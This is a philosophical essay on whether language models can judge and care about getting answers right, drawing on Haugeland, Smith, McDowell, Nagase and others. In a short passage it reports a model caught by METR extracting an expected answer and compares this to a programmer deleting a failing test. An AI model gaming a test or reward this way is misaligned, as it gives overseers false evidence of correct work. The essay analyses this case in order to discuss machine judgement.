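Fazi argues that language models have a unity of their own. In *The Computational Search for Unity*, an earlier article, she says that models perform synthesis, in the philosophical sense of combining many representations into one whole. To produce a sentence about 1,001, a model combines representations of the number, the question and everything earlier in the conversation. Fazi doesn't claim that models do this as human minds do, and she reserves judgement on whether they understand anything. She describes the result as the unity "of a structure, not of a self".

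This may be enough to bring two premises together. If a model represents both that 7 divides 1,001 and what a prime is, and each representation can affect what the model does with the other, the premises aren't split between two separate minds. Engineers can also aim for this kind of unity directly. *The Apperception Engine* describes a machine-learning system that Evans based on Kant's theory. The system takes in a sequence of sensory data and has to connect the elements by relations that satisfy Kant's conditions for a unified experience. So unity doesn't have to come from a human mind.

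Rödl means more than unity in this sense. A good railway timetable is also a whole in which everything is related to everything else, since moving one train may mean moving ten others, but it doesn't take itself to be correct. Fazi also says that for the model, an output is true if it is coherent with the model's representations. If that were the only standard, a coherent model could never be wrong about 1,001, and so it couldn't be right about it either.

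### Whether anything is at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland made the same point about thought in general. He told Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006) that nothing can be about the world unless it can get the world right or wrong. He believed that this possibility depends on somebody caring about the difference. His example is science, where scientists put their theories at risk because only some of the results they might observe would fit. Someone who could operate the instruments but didn't "give a damn" when a result contradicted the theory couldn't be a scientist.

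Haugeland distinguished two kinds of responsibility in scientists. Ordinary responsibility leads them to find out why an experiment and a theory disagree. The deeper kind may require them to give up the whole theory, and perhaps the way of working they built their careers on, if they can't resolve the disagreement after years of effort. He was confident that computers couldn't take either kind of responsibility.

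One of Haugeland's arguments was that a person can refuse to follow a rule on grounds of conscience, whereas a computer has to execute whatever program has the highest priority. This doesn't apply easily to language models. The program a model has to execute multiplies and adds numbers, and the model can no more refuse to do that than a person can refuse to let her neurons fire. A user's instructions are part of the text the model works on, and models often decline them. Haugeland would probably answer that a model that declines has only been trained to give some instructions priority over others. He thought it absurd, and even vile, to explain a person's conscience that way, but he would need to explain what else conscience involves.

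Smith's theory of intelligence draws a similar contrast. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he uses "reckoning" for the calculating ability at which computers excel, and "judgement" for dispassionate thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. The first term goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning "is but reckoning", as Haugeland points out in an essay on cognitive science. In passages that Mitchell quotes, Smith says that there must be a right and wrong for a system, and that the difference must also matter to it. He wrote this before systems like ChatGPT existed, but Mitchell thinks it remains true of them. They can talk about their beliefs and desires, but in her view they have no self for which anything is at stake.

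*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) objects that Smith's idea of judgement is highly idealised. A bored student who says that 1,001 is prime shows little ethical commitment, but she has still made a judgement, though a bad one. Smith could reply that he was describing a standard for human thinking to aspire to, but then falling short of it doesn't show that somebody isn't judging.

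In one sense of caring, a student cares what happens to her if she gets the answer wrong. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, explains Haugeland's view in roughly this way, on which computers have no sense of self that experience could enlarge or diminish. Haugeland also predicted that systems without this personal involvement couldn't understand talk about people. For example, to understand why a man is hurt when a colleague forgets his name, one has to know something about pride.

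A system may be able to understand pride without feeling it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) argues that Haugeland hasn't shown that understanding such feelings requires simulating the processes behind them, and that even a system that simulated those processes might not have the feelings.

The student may instead care whether the answer is *right*, which seems much more relevant to judgement. A mathematician who is indifferent to money, reputation and her health can still be unable to leave a gap in a proof. We can look for similar care in a system by seeing what it does when the right answer and the rewarded answer differ. A programmer who wants her program to work will fix the code when a test fails, but one who only wants the test to pass may delete the test. The model that METR caught extracting an expected answer behaved more like the programmer who only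 wants to pass. That is evidence about one model on certain tasks, and the model might behave differently on others, just as a person who cheats in an exam can still care about the truth elsewhere.

Epoché Magazine (2023) argues that, given enough time, we might make computers care, or "give a damn", by making them more responsive to their own limits and to a complex world. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) is more doubtful that anyone could simply add care. It reads Haugeland as saying that care makes understanding possible, so we shouldn't think of care as an extra component for a machine that already understands everything else. Even if that is right, it limits how developers could produce care, but doesn't show that a trained system could never have it.

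### Drill and upbringing

McDowell thinks people learn to respond to reasons by growing up among others who already do. Training a language model on what such people wrote might seem to leave out the most important part of this upbringing. Nagase's account of perceptual learning helps identify that part.

An expert radiologist can tell in less than a fifth of a second whether an x-ray shows a lesion. Nagase argues that radiologists acquire this ability by learning why a diseased lung looks different, as well as by looking at thousands of labelled pictures. When fluid fills the tiny air sacs in the lung, it stops x-rays from reaching the plate, which stays white in that area. Radiologists use this knowledge to train themselves to notice white patches in the lungs and ignore the ribs. X-ray technologists, who also see many plates, don't become nearly as good at spotting lesions.

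Nagase follows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in calling the first kind of learning drill and the second training. For him, a person's ability is rational if she can improve it by using connections between the things she notices. She doesn't have to reflect every time she uses it, so an instant diagnosis can be rational too.

The same contrast applies to testing whether a number is prime. Suppose one student has practised only on numbers for which testing 2, 3 and 5 is enough. Nothing in her practice shows her that larger numbers need more tests. Another student knows why testing small primes works. If n = a × b, then a and b can't both be greater than √n, or their product would be greater than n. So if n isn't prime, it has a divisor other than 1 that is no greater than √n. This student can work out how many tests any number needs.

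Training resembles drill because the training program doesn't explain anything to a model. It treats an explanation of the square-root rule as more text to predict, and it rewards a right answer without giving the reason it was right. But a model that has learned from many explanations may also learn to use them. If a user explains the rule and the system then applies it to 1,003 without further help, it has improved in the way Nagase describes, though the improvement, like other corrections, usually ends with the conversation. A system that recites the rule perfectly but still tests only 2, 3 and 5 has learned to state the rule without learning to apply it.

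People also teach children how to regard their mistakes. Macdonald quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we train children "to adopt a particular attitude towards a mistake in calculating". A child learns to treat a wrong sum as a mistake, not just a different sum, and to go back and find where it went wrong. Developers can reward a system for going back over its work. If they reward only correct final answers, checking may still develop because it leads to more reward. Many children start checking their sums because a teacher makes them, and some later do it because they want to get the sum right. This is one reply to the objection that such a system checks only for the sake of the reward.

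A human childhood may matter simply because it gives a person a history. McDowell doubts that we can make sense of a creature born at home in the space of reasons. Macdonald agrees that meaningful thoughts can't appear in an instant, but he thinks that training and learning shape our responses by selection, much as other natural processes do. He therefore wants McDowell to show how rational norms differ from functions that arise this way.

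One difference might be that people can reflect on how they came to believe something. Macdonald replies that some animals can also monitor their own thinking, and that science can presumably explain this ability. He is more tempted by the idea that reasoning involves freedom to choose what to believe, but he finds it hard to reconcile such freedom with natural laws, a problem that applies to people as much as to machines.

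A trained system has a history of correction, though a very unusual one. Nagase's test mainly concerns whether an ability is open to intelligent improvement, and a system could pass it without having had parents or teachers. McDowell could also require a human upbringing, but he would have to explain what that upbringing adds to a judgement about 1,001 beyond the abilities it normally produces.

### Testing the human standard

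It would be unfair to exclude machines by a standard that some people don't meet either. *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* argues more generally that we have to apply any criterion of thinking to people and machines alike, and that we should reject it if it implies that people don't think when we know that they do.

The table shows how the proposed differences apply to some less typical cases.

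| | Contact with the world | Lasts beyond one exchange | Can say why | Something at stake | Learned from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year-old child | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Honeybee | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Man with severe amnesia | Yes | Yes, with few memories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot without memory | Through text | No | Yes, perhaps inaccurately | Disputed | As text to predict |
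| Agent with tools and notes | Through tools | Yes | Yes, perhaps inaccurately | Disputed | As text, and while working |

The child, the bee and the chatbot can't be ranked on a single scale from less to more rational. The child and the bee have almost everything that critics find missing in a chatbot, but they can't say why they did anything, while the chatbot can give reasons on any subject.

Small children are a problem for any view on which a judgement must include a thought about oneself. Kraus (2024) points out that a child can judge on rational grounds that the sun is shining without being able to say or think that she is judging it. Kraus agrees with Boyle that rationality shouldn't require concepts of one's own mental states. So the requirement has to be only that the judgement implicitly includes some awareness of judging. Rödl can accept this, since he denies that this awareness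 is a second thought. But then he can't exclude a system from judging just because it never says anything about itself.

If the child really does judge now that the sun is shining, her future can't be what makes it a judgement. So one can't defend a stricter condition by saying that she will normally grow up to meet it. McDowell regards learning to respond to reasons as part of normal human maturation, and a language model has no normal course of growing up, but this difference concerns what the child will be able to do later.

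Nagase treats rationality as a matter of degree and uses bees as an example. A bee released at a random place can fly straight back to its hive using the sun and gravity, and it finds its way inside the hive by smell. Nagase counts both abilities as partly rational. But the bee can't combine them to plan a route through the hive to somewhere outside, so it has, in effect, two separate maps of space. He regards this as a defect in its rationality. AI systems can have similar gaps, as when a model outputs a rule correctly but doesn't apply it. On Nagase's account, this would make the system less rational without making it arational.

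McDowell accepts that a cat is aware of its prey and can even know things, but he thinks only someone with a language can respond to reasons as reasons. Nagase agrees that language makes a special difference, mainly because people use it to hold one another accountable and to discuss how they should live together. He thinks other animals can't fully take part because they can't explain themselves or correct us. That reason doesn't apply to a language model, which can do both in some fashion. One could still exclude it because nothing anyone says to it matters to it, but the criterion would then be having something at stake rather than having language.

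Adults with impaired reasoning are the hardest case. Davidson thought that only someone who interprets other people's speech can have beliefs. If we applied this strictly, a woman who had lost all understanding of language after a stroke would have no beliefs. Yet she may look for her glasses where she left them and be surprised when they aren't there. It seems more reasonable to weaken the condition than to deny that she thought they were there. (This is a question about belief, not about how much she matters morally.)

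A defender of Davidson or McDowell could say that she still belongs among those who reason because she shares a life with them. Her family interpret what she does, finish what she starts and treat her as one of themselves. This argument explains a lot about how they ought to treat her, but it also implies that anything that shared a human life in the right way would belong, perhaps including a pet or an artificial companion. Nor does it settle whether she made a particular judgement, since her family could be wrong about that however close they are to her.

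Other conditions for judgement must also be weaker than they first appeared. A man with amnesia can judge that 1,001 isn't prime even though he will forget it in ten minutes, so a judge needn't have a lasting memory. Someone so depressed that she no longer cares what happens to her can still see that 1,001 isn't prime because it equals 7 × 143, so a judge's own welfare needn't depend on the answer. A person who worked out arithmetic alone from a few examples could judge primes as well as anyone who had a teacher, so a judge needn't have been taught.

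A judge must be able to treat her own answer as something that could be wrong, and none of these people gives us a reason to weaken that requirement. The depressed woman would withdraw her answer if she found a slip in the multiplication, and the man with amnesia would too if someone pointed it out in time. Even the child may look up again if her father says that it's raining. The bee adjusts its course, but it's much less clear whether it ever considers itself mistaken. Although the bee has a life to lose, a system would have a better claim than the bee to meet this requirement if it distrusted a faulty tool, refused to give up a correct answer under pressure and went back to repair what depended on a wrong one.
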